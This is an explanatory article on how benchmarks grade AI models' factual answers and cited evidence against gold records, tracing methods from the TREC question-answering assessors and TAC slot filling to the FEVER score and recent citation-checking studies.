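# Grading factual answers and their cited evidence against reference records

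## What it means to grade an answer and its evidence against a record

Benchmarks are test sets that measure what an AI model can do. Many contain factual questions whose answers the makers already know. People cannot grade thousands of responses by hand every time a new model appears, so a program or a second language model usually grades them. Some benchmarks score only the answer, while others also require the model to cite its evidence. The grader must then check whether the cited source is real and whether it supports the answer.

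All of these tests have the same parts. The model under test receives a *question* and returns a *response*, which includes any sources it cites. The *gold record* stores the accepted answer to that question and the evidence that establishes it. A *judge*, or grader, compares the response with the gold record and assigns a *label*.

Evidence needs to be graded separately because answer scores alone may barely distinguish models. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on questions about scientific papers. A language-model judge scored them between 4.75 and 5.00 out of 5 for factual accuracy, while the share of their quotations that appeared in the paper ranged from 70 to 85 percent. The accuracy scores deserve some caution because a single Gemini model graded every system, including Gemini models, but the quotation figures come from text matching, which does not depend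 on the judge.

### What the gold record holds

The record below is an illustration. Its evidence comes from *Marie Curie*, the NobelPrize.org page on her chemistry prize.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | In which year did Marie Curie receive the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? |
| Accepted answer | 1911 |
| Variants | "in 1911"; "nineteen eleven" |
| Tolerance | None: the year must match exactly |
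| Date at which the answer holds | Any date after the award |
| Source identifier | NobelPrize.org, facts page for Chemistry 1911 |
| Supporting passage | "Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1911" |

Tolerance matters most for large or measured quantities. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned up SimpleQA, OpenAI's widely used set of short factual questions, and added an acceptable range to many numeric records. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the recorded answer is 8,282, and any figure from 8,199 to 8,365 now earns credit, including a response of 8,333 that was marked incorrect under the older instructions. Counts of up to 50 still need an exact match, while medium quantities get a margin of about 1 percent and very large ones about 5 percent. Adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

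The record includes a date field because some answers change. The answer to "Who is the governor of Assam?" changes every few years, so a grader using an undated record will eventually mark an up-to-date answer wrong. SimpleQA avoids this problem by including only questions whose answers should not change.

Evidence fields can contain more than a single link. For each required section of a paper, Imran and Solanky's records give up to three verbatim quotations, any one of which is enough to support the answer. A response must cite one from every required section. They first considered storing a single passage per question, but dropped the idea after seeing models cite sound passages other than the chosen one.

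### The order of the decision

The judge labels each answer *strong*, *weak*, *refused* or *wrong* by working through a sequence of questions, and some answers end the sequence early.

A response that does not commit to an answer is labeled "refused". Hedging alone is not a refusal. Under the instructions of Haas and colleagues, a response may mention several candidates as long as it settles on one, and the judge then marks that one. If the response leaves the choice open, it counts as "not attempted". Otherwise a model could list several guesses and get credit whenever one was right.

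The grader checks whether the answer matches the record, allowing for variants and tolerance. A committed answer that does not match is wrong, whatever it cites. A partly right answer is graded weak at best.

The judge turns to the evidence only after checking the answer. The *identity check* tests whether the cited source exists and is the one in the gold record, or an accepted equivalent. The *support check* tests whether the cited passage establishes the claim it is cited for. A right answer is strong if it passes both checks, and weak if it fails either or cites nothing.

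The identity check and the support check often give different results, so one cannot replace the other. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper is real and the model gave its details correctly, but SimpleQA is designed to exclude time-sensitive questions. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap across research agents that write cited reports. For the leading commercial models, more than 94 percent of links worked, but the linked page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. Checking that a link works is a weaker test than the identity check, because it does not compare the page with a record. The support test is also strict, since it fails any claim about which the judge is uncertain. Even so, the gap is probably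 too large for strictness alone to explain.

Whether a reference supports the content is also harder to judge than whether the reference is right. Fan and colleagues compared their automatic judge with two human annotators on just over 120 claims. The judge agreed with the annotators on 97.0 percent of decisions about whether the reference was right and 87.9 percent of decisions about support.

Some projects run only part of the sequence. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of mathematics problems, checks whether a cited work can be found but not whether it proves anything. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), human reviewers check that the source resolves, matches its name and supports the specific claim, and they also require it to appear on a list of authorised sources.

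### No standard set of labels

Projects name and divide the labels differently. No scheme has become standard, although a four-way division dates back to the human assessors of the question-answering contests that began in 1999.

The scheme most similar to the four labels above comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research. It sorts responses into correct, incorrect and refusal, then sorts the correct ones into grounded, misgrounded (the source does not support the claim) and ungrounded (no source). A right answer with a bad source counts as a hallucination, like a false answer, while a right answer with no source counts as incomplete, like a refusal. The study treats them differently because a bad citation is itself a false assertion, whereas a missing one asserts nothing. The label weak covers both cases, so a judge that uses it should also note which check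 failed.

Grading schemes treat partial answers differently. If a question asks for the names of Barack Obama's two daughters and the response is "Malia", Haas and colleagues mark it incorrect. The legal study codes partly correct answers as correct. *Jarvis* (2026), which evaluates a speech assistant, has a separate label, PARTIAL, for answers that give only part of the recorded fact. Another label, GOLD_BROKEN, applies to the record itself and marks references that no correct answer could have matched.

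Grading schemes also disagree about responses without a firm answer. When a model offers "X or Y" without choosing, Haas and colleagues count the question as not attempted, while *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) counts the response as incorrect unless every candidate is right. Many schemes give a plain "I don't know" its own label, such as "no answer" in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), but the grading prompt in *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs* (2026) treats it as incorrect. Two benchmarks can therefore report different error rates for identical behaviour, even when their judges apply the rules correctly.

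### Six responses to one question

The following responses to the Curie question are invented for illustration. The judge applies the record above to the letter.

| Response | Answer | Identity check | Support check | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1911, citing the recorded page | Matches | Pass | Pass | Strong |
| 1911, no source | Matches | Nothing to check | Nothing to check | Weak |
| 1911, citing a page on the 1903 prize | Matches | Fail | Fail | Weak |
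| 1903 | Does not match | Not reached | Not reached | Wrong |
| "I don't know" | None | Not reached | Not reached | Refused |
| 1911, citing a valid page missing from the record | Matches | Fail | Pass | Weak, though it deserves strong |

The answer 1903 is a natural mistake, since Curie shared the physics prize that year. The third response cites *Nobel Prize in Physics 1903*, which describes how Becquerel and the Curies divided that prize and doesn't mention 1911. NobelPrize.org also has a facts page called *Marie Curie* for her physics prize, which includes the line "Also awarded: Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1911". A response citing that page would fail the identity check but pass the support check, though a judge that went by the page's title would miss the supporting line.

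The last response cites *Marie Curie*, a page from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the chemistry prize. The page gives the prize and the year, and few sources would be more authoritative. The record does not list the page, so a judge that follows the record withholds the credit. A *record gap* is a correct answer or valid source that the gold record fails to list.

Gaps in reference records are common enough that benchmark makers warn of them. *CulturalCrosswords* (2026), a set of crossword clues in several languages, credits listed alternatives to the reference answer and notes that unlisted ones may also be correct. Gaps can have a very large effect on scores. For questions built on a false premise, Imran and Solanky at first credited a response only if its citations came from a stored set of refuting passages. When they instead accepted any passage that actually occurs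 in the paper, scores rose by roughly 65 points with no change in the models' behavior. Some of that rise may not come from fixing gaps, because the looser rule does not require the passage to refute the premise. Another remedy is to give the grader information beyond the record. The grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) also receives a factual note assembled from Wikipedia, which it consults when an answer matches none of the references.

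### Rules and language models as judges

A rule-based judge is a program that compares text by fixed steps. It might strip punctuation and test whether the answer equals an accepted string, or whether a number falls inside a range. It gives the same verdict every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it can match only the forms its author anticipated. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) defines a language-model judge as one that receives the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and written instructions, and returns a verdict. Such a judge can treat "Natasha" and "Sasha" as names for the same daughter, but its verdicts depend on the model and the wording of its instructions. Li and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6 at about $12 per 1,000 judgments, compared with about 4 cents for a specialised judge that returns only a label and its probabilities.

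Many projects combine text matching with grading by a language model. For search questions, *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) runs exact matching first and uses a language model to grade only the answers that don't match. This can recover correct answers in unexpected wording, but it cannot catch wrong answers that exact matching accepted. Imran and Solanky instead use a language model to grade the answer and a text matcher to check the quotations. They rejected matching quotations by similarity of meaning because an invented quotation on the right topic could pass.

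### Two kinds of error, and a measure of agreement

A judge can err by giving credit to a response that does not deserve it (a *false match*) or by denying credit to one that does (a *false miss*).

A grader can mark many correct answers wrong, and these errors may be more common in some conditions than in others. In one experiment in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a strict parser accepted only 154 of 800 responses. Every rejected response contained the right answer followed by a source marker that the prompt had requested, and the same parser accepted all 800 once the researchers deleted the marker. All 154 responses accepted at first were to questions without a misleading hint. Models added the marker more often when a hint was present, so the difference in formatting looked like evidence that hints mislead models.

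An apparent mistake by the tested model may be an error in the grader or the benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts these cases into model errors, grader errors and benchmark errors, which cover defective questions and reference solutions. In that paper, grader errors arise mainly when a rule fails to recognise a correct formula written in an equivalent form.

Researchers measure how often a judge errs by having people label a sample of the responses it labeled, then comparing the two sets of labels in a table. The table below, from *Beyond Case Law* (2026), shows this comparison for a model's answers to legal questions, as shares of all the answers.

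| | Human label: correct | Human label: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge label: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% (false matches) |
| Judge label: incorrect | 10.8% (false misses) | 27.1% |

The judge, a language model, agreed with the human labels on 88.3 percent of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, it rejected an answer that humans had marked correct. It marked 62.1 percent of the tested model's answers correct, compared with 72.0 percent by the human labels. The judge tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required, so strict grading is not limited to rule-based graders.

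Raw agreement flatters a judge when one label dominates. If nine responses in ten are correct, a judge that accepts everything agrees with a careful human 90 percent of the time without reading a word. *Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of responses on which the two graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at its usual rate but independently of the other. For each label, the share of responses to which one grader gave that label is multiplied by the share to which the other gave it, and pₑ is the sum of these products. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance agreement gives 0, which is also the score of the judge that accepts everything. Kappa treats false matches and false misses alike, so it cannot replace the table. It can be computed for any pair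 of graders, so a reader has to check which pair a published figure describes. The 0.88 in *Beyond Case Law*, for example, measures agreement between two human raters, not between the judge and a human.

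## 1999 to 2005: human assessors judge answers with their documents

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a series of workshops run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST gives competing research teams the same documents and the same questions, then scores what their systems return. In the earlier contests, systems returned ranked lists of documents. In 1999 NIST added a question-answering track, in which systems had to return answers to questions such as "Who invented the paper clip?"

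Each response paired a short string of text with the identifier of one newswire document meant to support it. The collection for 2002 held about 1,033,000 articles from the Associated Press, the New York Times and the Xinhua News Agency. Because every source came from this fixed collection, the assessors could concentrate on whether a cited document supported the answer, without checking that it existed.

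### From two labels to four

In 1999 the assessors had only two labels, correct and incorrect, according to NIST's *Question Answering Collections*, a guide to the contest data. In 2000 they gained a third, *unsupported*, for a string that contained the right answer but came with a document that did not show it was right. NIST then published two scores for every *run* (one system's responses to all the questions). The strict score counted unsupported responses as wrong, and the lenient score counted them as correct.

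The length of the responses led to a fourth label. Systems in the first three contests returned snippets of text, and a snippet earned credit if the answer appeared anywhere in it. For the question "What river in the US is known as the Big Muddy?", assessors in 2001 accepted both "the Mississippi" and "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico". NIST had planned to ask for exact answers in 2000 but dropped the plan because it "could not come up with a reasonable definition", according to its *TREC-9 Track Specifics*.

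NIST required exact answers from 2002 anyway and let assessors judge exactness, with some guidance. "Mississippi river" was exact enough, although "river" adds nothing, while an ungrammatical string such as "Mississippi in" generally was not. The definitions below follow *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), a study of the 2002 contest by the NIST researcher Ellen Voorhees. The accompanying examples are invented.

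| Label | Meaning | Illustration for the Big Muddy question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Exactly a right answer, and the document supports it | "the Mississippi", with an article that gives the nickname |
| Inexact | A right answer that the document supports, but with extra or missing words | "Mississippi floods of spring", with the same article |
| Unsupported | A right answer that the document does not support | "the Mississippi", with an article on barge traffic that never mentions the nickname |
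| Wrong | No right answer, or a string that does not respond to the question | "the Hudson", with any article |

"Correct" corresponds to "strong" in the previous section, while "inexact" and "unsupported" both fall under "weak". Only correct responses counted toward the official score, so a right answer with an unsuitable document scored the same as a wrong one.

An answer could be judged "correct" without being true, however. Under the rules for 2000, summarised in NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation*, assessors accepted an answer if its document from the collection supported it, even if the document was mistaken.

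### Questions with no answer in the collection

From 2001, some questions had no known answer in the collection, and the correct response was the string "NIL". There were 49 such questions in 2001, 46 in 2002 and 30 in 2003.

A system that returns NIL claims that the collection contains no answer. Unlike a refusal, this claim can be right or wrong. Many systems returned NIL when they had only failed to find an answer, as Voorhees observed of the 2002 runs. NIL could therefore mean either "there is no answer" or "I don't know", which later benchmarks try to distinguish.

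Systems differed widely in how often they returned NIL in 2004. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports each run's NIL precision (the share of its NIL responses that were right) and NIL recall (the share of the unanswerable questions for which it returned NIL). NIL was right for 22 of the 230 short factual questions that year. The run from Language Computer Corporation had a precision of 0.857 and a recall of 0.545, which works out at 14 NIL responses, 12 of them right. The run from the University of Wales, Bangor, had a precision of 0.247 and a recall of 0.864, which works out at about 77 NIL responses, of which 19 were right and about 58 were for questions that had answers.

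NIL was the correct response when the collection held no answer, but confirming that required a thorough search of a million articles. When NIST's assessors prepared the 2001 questions, they found no answer to some of them, and competing systems then found correct answers in the collection, according to NIST's *Main Task* (2002). In 2002, NIST accepted NIL only if the assessors had found no answer and no system had returned a correct one. This rule corrected the reference record when a system found an answer the assessors had missed, but NIL would still be wrongly accepted if the systems had missed it too.

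### Assessors disagreed, and the rankings barely moved

Everything else in the track was measured against human judgment, so NIST tested how reliable that judgment was. In 1999 three assessors independently judged the responses to each question. Voorhees and her colleague Dawn Tice reported in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (2000) that the assessors disagreed on 6 percent of the answer strings. The sets of strings they judged correct had a mean overlap of .641, where overlap is the number of strings that all of them accepted divided by the number that at least one accepted.

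The 6 percent figure makes the assessors' agreement look stronger than it was, because 32,159 of the 37,927 responses judged that year were incorrect. The overlap, which excludes strings that every assessor rejected, shows that assessors often differed over which answers deserved credit.

Many of the disputes were about how much detail an answer needs. Assessors disagreed about how complete a date to require for the storming of the Bastille and how precise a location to require for Harry Truman's birthplace. A question about the Taj Mahal raised a different problem, because a casino has the same name. By 2004, NIST's written rules required an answer to refer to the "famous" entity, so the casino did not count.

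Assessors had more to disagree about when answers had to be exact. In 2002 three assessors again judged every question, and they disagreed on 1,886 of 15,948 responses, or 11.8 percent. They disagreed on about half of the 3,725 responses that at least one assessor labeled something other than wrong. A third of the disputes were only between correct and inexact. For the question "Who is Tom Cruise married to?", some assessors accepted "Kidman" and others wanted "Nicole Kidman", while some thought "actress Nicole Kidman" had too many words.

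Assessors also disagreed about support. Voorhees found that at least one assessor chose "unsupported" in 606 of the 1,886 disputed cases. In 228 of them, the assessors were divided only between "correct" and "unsupported", so they all accepted the answer but disagreed about whether the document supported it.

The ranking of the systems nevertheless stayed much the same whichever assessor's labels NIST used. Researchers compare two rankings with *Kendall's tau*:

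τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Here n is the number of runs, C is the number of pairs of runs that both rankings order the same way, and D is the number that they order oppositely. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. At a tau of 0.8, the rankings disagree on the order of one pair in ten.

For 1999, rankings based on a single assessor had an average tau of 0.956 with the official ranking, which combined all three assessors' judgments. For 2002, the average was 0.945 when the score was the number of correct responses, and 0.930 under the official measure, which also rewarded systems for ranking their surest answers first. Under the official measure, there were 177 cases where a single-assessor ranking reversed the official order of two runs. Only four of these were between runs whose scores differed by 0.05 or more (on a scale from 0 to 1), and none were between runs that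 differed by 0.07 or more.

The rankings probably held because one assessor's standard applied to every system. An assessor who insisted on a full date denied credit to every run that gave only the year, so scores fell together and their order stayed the same. But a system that habitually returned surnames would lose more credit than its rivals under an assessor who wanted full names. The choice of questions mattered at least as much as the choice of assessor. Voorhees compared pairs of runs on separate random sets of questions and estimated that, with 500 questions, two runs' scores had to differ by at least 0.07 before the chance of ranking them in the wrong order fell below 5 percent.

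All of this supports comparisons among runs that assessors judged, but it does not make the scores exact or cover systems introduced after the judging ended.

### The first automatic graders

A team that changed its system wanted to know the next day whether the change had helped, but it could not call on NIST's assessors. The old judgments were of limited use by themselves. When systems return ranked documents, a program can look up each document by its identifier to see whether people have already judged it. Answer strings have no identifiers, two systems seldom return exactly the same string, and a program cannot easily tell whether a small difference matters.

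NIST's partial solution was the *answer pattern*, a regular expression (a formula that describes a set of strings). For example, the invented pattern `(Mount |Mt\. )?Vesuvius` matches "Vesuvius", "Mount Vesuvius" and "Mt. Vesuvius". Ken Litkowski, of the firm CL Research, wrote patterns for several years' questions from the responses that the assessors had accepted. Each entry in the 2004 files that NIST distributes contains a question number, a pattern and the documents in which assessors had accepted an exact answer.

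Such an entry is an early gold record, with accepted answers, variants and source identifiers. It has no supporting passage, so a program using it can check which document a response cites but not what the document establishes. The patterns also did not enforce exactness, which is why NIST's *2003 QA Main Task* (2003) describes that year's set as "minimal".

*How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (Breck, Burger and colleagues, 2000) describes Qaviar, a program that scores a response by the fraction of a stored answer's words it contains, after reducing words to their stems and dropping common ones such as "the". Qaviar accepts any response that scores above a chosen threshold. For example, the stored answer to "Who coined the term El Niño?" is "Peruvian fishermen". The response "Fisherman: They called it El Niño" contains one of the two words, so it scores one half.

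The program agreed with NIST's assessors on 93 to 95 percent of the 1999 responses, depending on the threshold, and its ranking of the 41 runs had a tau of 0.920 with the official ranking. With the threshold at one quarter, it accepted 6.6 percent of the incorrect responses and rejected 6.4 percent of the correct ones. Because incorrect responses were far more common, these similar rates produced 2,125 false matches and only 372 false misses. About 28 percent of the responses it accepted were wrong. Changing the threshold could not fix some errors. For example, the program discarded "in" as a common word, so it also discarded "IN", the postal code for Indiana, which is a valid answer to "Where is South Bend?"

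Breck and colleagues intended Qaviar for daily use within a single team and warned that it could not adapt to answers missing from its key. It graded the answer without checking the document.

### Strict and lenient matching

Researchers who used NIST's files usually reported two automatic scores. Under *strict* matching, a response earned credit if its string matched a pattern and its document appeared on the list for that question. Under *lenient* matching, the string only had to match a pattern. The names come from two scores that NIST had published since 2000, but NIST based those on the judgments of assessors who had read the documents.

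*Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) gives an example of a correct answer that its cited document does not support. The question is "Who was the first black heavyweight champion?" and the response is "Jack Johnson". The document describes the boxer Joe Louis as the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to be allowed near the crown. A reader can infer that Johnson had come close to the title or held it, but not that he was the first black champion, so an assessor would mark the response unsupported.

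The table compares this response with two hypothetical ones that give the same answer.

| Document cited with "Jack Johnson" | Assessor | Lenient matching | Strict matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article on Louis | Unsupported | Credit (false match) | No credit |
| A listed article that calls Johnson the first black champion | Correct | Credit | Credit |
| An unlisted article that calls Johnson the first black champion | Correct | Credit | No credit (false miss) |

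Strict matching gets the first case right only because the article on Louis is not on the list. It checks whether the cited document is on the list instead of whether the document supports the answer, which works only if the list of good documents is nearly complete.

The lenient score could include many false matches. Some systems found their answers on the web and then searched the TREC collection for a document to attach. One of them, which Lin had helped to build, failed to find a supporting document for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. Ignoring the documents could inflate such a system's score by up to a third.

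Researchers knew strict matching gave scores that were too low and lenient matching gave scores that were too high. They assumed the two scores would bracket a system's true performance closely enough to be useful. Lin was the first to test this assumption.

### How reliable the stored records were

Lin began with the runs that NIST's assessors had already judged. These should have been the easiest case because the records came from those runs. The table shows the tau between the official ranking and each automatic ranking.

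| Contest | Strict matching | Lenient matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.817 | 0.820 |
| 2003 | 0.883 | 0.807 |

NIST aimed for 0.9, and different human assessors had exceeded that. In 2002, strict matching reversed the order of 192 of 2,211 pairs of runs. In 38 of those pairs, the official scores differed by more than 0.05, the margin Lin used for a meaningful difference. The automatic scores were a rough guide to the official ranking, and they already contained errors that the choice of assessor almost never caused.

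Lin then tested the records against answers known to be good. A person extracted an answer from the collection by hand for each of the first hundred questions from 2002. Apart from differences of opinion, this run should have scored 1.0, but strict matching gave it 0.53.

Lin also used the handmade answers to build 101 artificial runs with a known number of correct responses, from 0 to 100, adding the easiest questions first. Strict matching undercounted the correct responses in these runs as well. It had rejected nearly half of the handmade answers, which one person had found by reading articles for a hundred questions. Lin did not report a lenient score for these answers, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from missing documents and how much from patterns that were too narrow.

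The document lists were short because NIST compiled them by *pooling*, in which people judge only what the competing systems return. Pooling had worked well in the document-ranking contests, where each system could contribute its top hundred documents per question. An earlier study had found that rankings began to suffer when that number fell below fifty. In the question-answering track of 2002 and 2003, each run contributed one document per question. The lists averaged 3.95 documents per question in 2002 and 3.90 in 2003, and Lin found many more suitable documents with even a casual look through the collection.

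The systems also resembled one another. NIST supplied a ranked list of documents for teams without their own search engine, and 10 of the 36 participants in 2001 used only that list. Systems that search the same documents tend to cite the same ones, so extra participants added less to the record than the same number of independent systems would have.

To test how a new system would score, Lin removed each run's contributions from the document list and scored the run again. Lin removed the contributions of runs from the same organisation together, since these runs tended to cite similar documents. Every score fell. The best run of 2003 dropped from 0.649 to 0.446 and from first place to seventh.

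Higher-scoring runs tended to lose more. A strong system answers questions that other systems miss, and it may be the only one to have contributed a good document for them. A record built from the responses of known systems therefore underrates new systems, especially those that succeed where the old ones failed.

Researchers could still compare two new systems with each other if the bias affected both equally. Lin tested whether it did by removing the contributions of two runs at a time. For 2002, this reversed the order of 230 pairs, 48 of which had official scores more than 0.05 apart. The largest official gap among the reversed pairs was 0.254. The corresponding figures for 2003 were 245, 49 and 0.262. A researcher with only the stored record could therefore have preferred the worse of two new methods even when human assessors would have scored them about 0.25 apart.

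NIST never meant its files to serve as a complete test. Voorhees wrote in 2003 that the track's judgments could not accurately score a run the assessors had not seen. Researchers still published comparisons based on the files because they had nothing better.

Lin considered several ways to build a fuller record. One was to have each system return a ranked list of documents as well as an answer, so that assessors could judge perhaps a hundred per question. NIST planned to do this in 2005, although it meant adding a second task to the contest. Another method, which took less work, was to start from the answer and search for documents that contain it. For the volcano that destroyed Pompeii, a search for articles containing both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius" finds only 28 in the collection. People still have to read them, because an article can contain both words without supporting the answer, as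 does one about vineyards near the ruins.

Working backwards fails for other questions. Too many articles mention both Berlin and Germany for anyone to read them all. The collection contains at least two heights for Mount Everest, from different surveys, and an assessor who starts from one of them will miss articles that give the other. Some good evidence does not contain the answer. An article dated Thursday, January 20, 1994 notes that Friday is the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death. A reader can work out that Lenin died on January 21, 1924, but a search for "Lenin" and "1924" would not find it.

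Lin thought a more flexible search could avoid many of these problems. Assessors would search the collection repeatedly, taking new search terms from the articles they had just read, and stop when good documents became rare. The record would then depend less on what the competing systems found.

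## 2009 to 2020: points only for answers with the right evidence

In 2009 NIST began another series of contests in which people judged answers together with their evidence, the Knowledge Base Population contests at its Text Analysis Conference (TAC). They grew partly out of the question-answering track at TREC. In a task called *slot filling*, each system received the name of a person or organisation and filled in fields, or slots, about it, such as spouse, city of birth or founders. By 2014 there were 41 slots, based on the fact boxes in Wikipedia articles. The system also had to justify each value by pointing to text in a collection of about 2.1 million news articles, web pages and forum threads.

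Over time, the contests required systems to cite their evidence more precisely. At first a system only had to give a document's identifier. In 2013 it had to mark one or two sentences, and in 2014 it could mark up to four passages of at most 150 characters each, from as many as four documents, which let it combine facts. Ellis, Getman and Strassel give an example in *Overview of Linguistic Resource for the TAC KBP 2014 Evaluations*. Four passages, each supplying one fact, together support the answer that Sheila Lukins's country of residence was the United States: she died at her Manhattan home, Manhattan is in New York City, the city is in New York, and New York is a US state.

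### Separate grades for the value and its justification

Assessors from the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania graded each response's value and its justification separately, following the rules in *TAC KBP 2014 Assessment* (Ellis, 2014). A value was correct if it suited the slot and the marked text supported it. Assessors could read a sentence or two on either side of that text for context. A value was inexact if the text supported it but the wording was incomplete, padded or less informative than a name elsewhere in the document. Any other value was wrong. A justification could be correct, wrong, "inexact-short" (some necessary information was missing) or "inexact-long" (all the necessary information was there, but with too much unrelated text).

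The rules include an article about Apple. Its first sentence gives the company's founding date, and the third sentence lists Steve Wozniak, Steve Jobs and Ronald Wayne as founders without repeating the company's name. The table applies the rules to invented responses for the slot "founded by".

| Value | Marked text | Grade for the value | Grade for the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs | First and third sentences | Correct | Correct |
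| Jobs | First and third sentences | Inexact | Correct |
| Steve Jobs | Third sentence only | Correct, since the first sentence is close enough to count as context | Inexact-short |
| Steve Jobs | Both sentences and much unrelated text | Correct | Inexact-long |
| Steve Jobs | A sentence from another article about Jobs's house | Wrong | Wrong |
| Bill Gates | First and third sentences | Wrong | Wrong |

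TREC's assessors would have labeled the fifth response "unsupported". TAC's assessors marked it wrong, so the values they marked wrong included true ones with bad evidence. Like TREC's assessors, they also accepted false values that the text supported. If a document stated that Barack Obama married George W. Bush in 2008, and nothing nearby showed that this was a joke or an error, "George Bush" counted as a correct value for Obama's spouse.

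Assessors could use outside knowledge to work out what a name referred to, but not to supply a missing fact. A sentence saying that Mary Todd Lincoln died in Springfield was not enough to justify "Illinois" as her state of death, but it was enough when combined with a sentence about a brewery in Springfield, Illinois. The assessor could look up whether both sentences referred to the same Springfield, but the marked text had to include the fact that the city was in Illinois.

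The task description from TAC (2014) defines two scores. One ignores the positions of the marked text, and the other credits a value only if both the value and its justification are correct. Inexact values receive no credit under either score.

Assessors also labelled a value *redundant* if the system had already returned the same thing under a different name, such as "Bill Clinton" and "William Jefferson Clinton". They grouped equivalent values and gave each group credit once. The same label covered values that were already in the reference knowledge base or, in 2014, in Wikipedia. The contests up to 2012 penalised these known values, while those of 2013 and 2014 counted them as correct but left them out of an additional score.

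The main score combined *precision* (P), the share of a system's responses that earned credit, with *recall* (R), the share of all known correct values that the system found:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose a system answers the Apple question with "Steve Jobs", "Steven Jobs", "Steve Wozniak" and "Bill Gates", with good justification for the first three. The two names for Jobs count once, so two of the four responses earn credit and precision is 0.5. The system found two of the three founders, so recall is 0.67 and F is 0.57.

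Surdeanu's *Overview of the TAC2013 Knowledge Base Population Evaluation* shows how much the evidence requirement affected scores. The best system had an F of 37.28 (out of 100) when the marked text had to be right, 37.69 when the right document was enough, and 40.17 when the scorer ignored the evidence. Part of the last increase was an artefact, because without the documents the scorer merged identical job titles held at different organisations. Most systems that found a good document could also mark suitable text in it. University College Dublin's system was an exception because it had a bug in how it reported text positions, and its F rose from 4.17 to 20.97 when the scorer ignored the evidence.

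TAC's assessors judged the pooled responses of all the systems rather than relying on a record written in advance. They also judged a set of responses that the Consortium's annotators had prepared by searching the collection for up to two hours per name. In 2014 the annotators' set had a precision of 88 percent but a recall of only 59 percent, so using it as the gold record would have left out about two-fifths of the values that assessors accepted.

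Pooling may have introduced a different error. In a related task on sentiment, Ellis and colleagues found that annotators' recall was lower than expected. They suspected that the annotators were more lenient when shown a system's answer than when searching for answers themselves, but had not yet tested this.

### Programs that predict the assessors' verdicts

TAC also ran a task, *slot filler validation*, in which programs did the assessors' job. A program received the responses from all the slot-filling systems and marked each one 1 (correct or redundant) or −1 (wrong or inexact). The task began in 2010 as an exercise in *textual entailment*, in which the program received a document and a sentence such as "Steve Jobs founded Apple" and had to decide whether the document established the sentence.

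By 2014 the score measured how useful a validation program's verdicts were. Under the guidelines from TAC (2014), the organisers deleted every response the program had marked −1, rescored each slot-filling system and compared the new F with the old one. For example, suppose there were ten correct values to find and a system returned ten values, five of them correct. Its precision, recall and F are all 0.5. A validation program then deletes four of the wrong values, leaving one in place (a false match), and also deletes one correct value (a false miss). Precision rises to 0.8, recall falls to 0.4 and F rises to 0.53.

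The guidelines allowed programs to analyse the text more closely or to combine the outputs of several systems. A program could therefore predict a verdict by counting how many systems agreed on a value. That might raise F, but it would not check whether the evidence supported the value.

### The FEVER score

TAC needed assessors for every contest, whereas FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) stored the evidence in advance so that a program could do the scoring. For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 short claims based on Wikipedia, many deliberately altered. Annotators then labeled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified the decision, grouped into sets that were each enough to justify the label. A system receives only the claim and must return a label and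 the evidence sentences it found in Wikipedia.

The *FEVER score* is the share of claims that meet two conditions:

1. The label is right.
2. If the label is "supported" or "refuted", the returned sentences include at least one complete set from the record.

About 17 percent of the claims need more than one sentence as evidence. For example, one claim places the Rodney King riots in the most populous county in the United States. One sentence in the record, from the article on the riots, says they took place in Los Angeles County. The other, from the article on the county, says it is the most populous. The table shows how four invented responses would score.

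| Label returned | Sentences returned | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Both | 1 | 1 |
| Supported | Only the one about the riots | 1 | 0 |
| Supported | Both, plus an irrelevant one | 1 | 1 |
| Refuted | Both | 0 | 0 |

The second response earns nothing because it has the right label but only half of the evidence. The system might have used other sources to establish that Los Angeles County is the most populous, but its evidence does not show this. Under the labels used here, the response is weak. The third response gets full credit because the score does not penalise an irrelevant sentence, which TAC's assessors might have marked as inexact-long.

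The first system that Thorne and colleagues built labeled 50.91 percent of the test claims correctly, but only 31.87 percent when it also had to return the right evidence. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of a public contest that the team then ran with new test claims. The winner had a label accuracy of 68.21 percent and a FEVER score of 64.21. Another entry ranked seventh in label accuracy, with 57.32 percent, but 22nd of 24 in the contest, with a FEVER score of 22.89.

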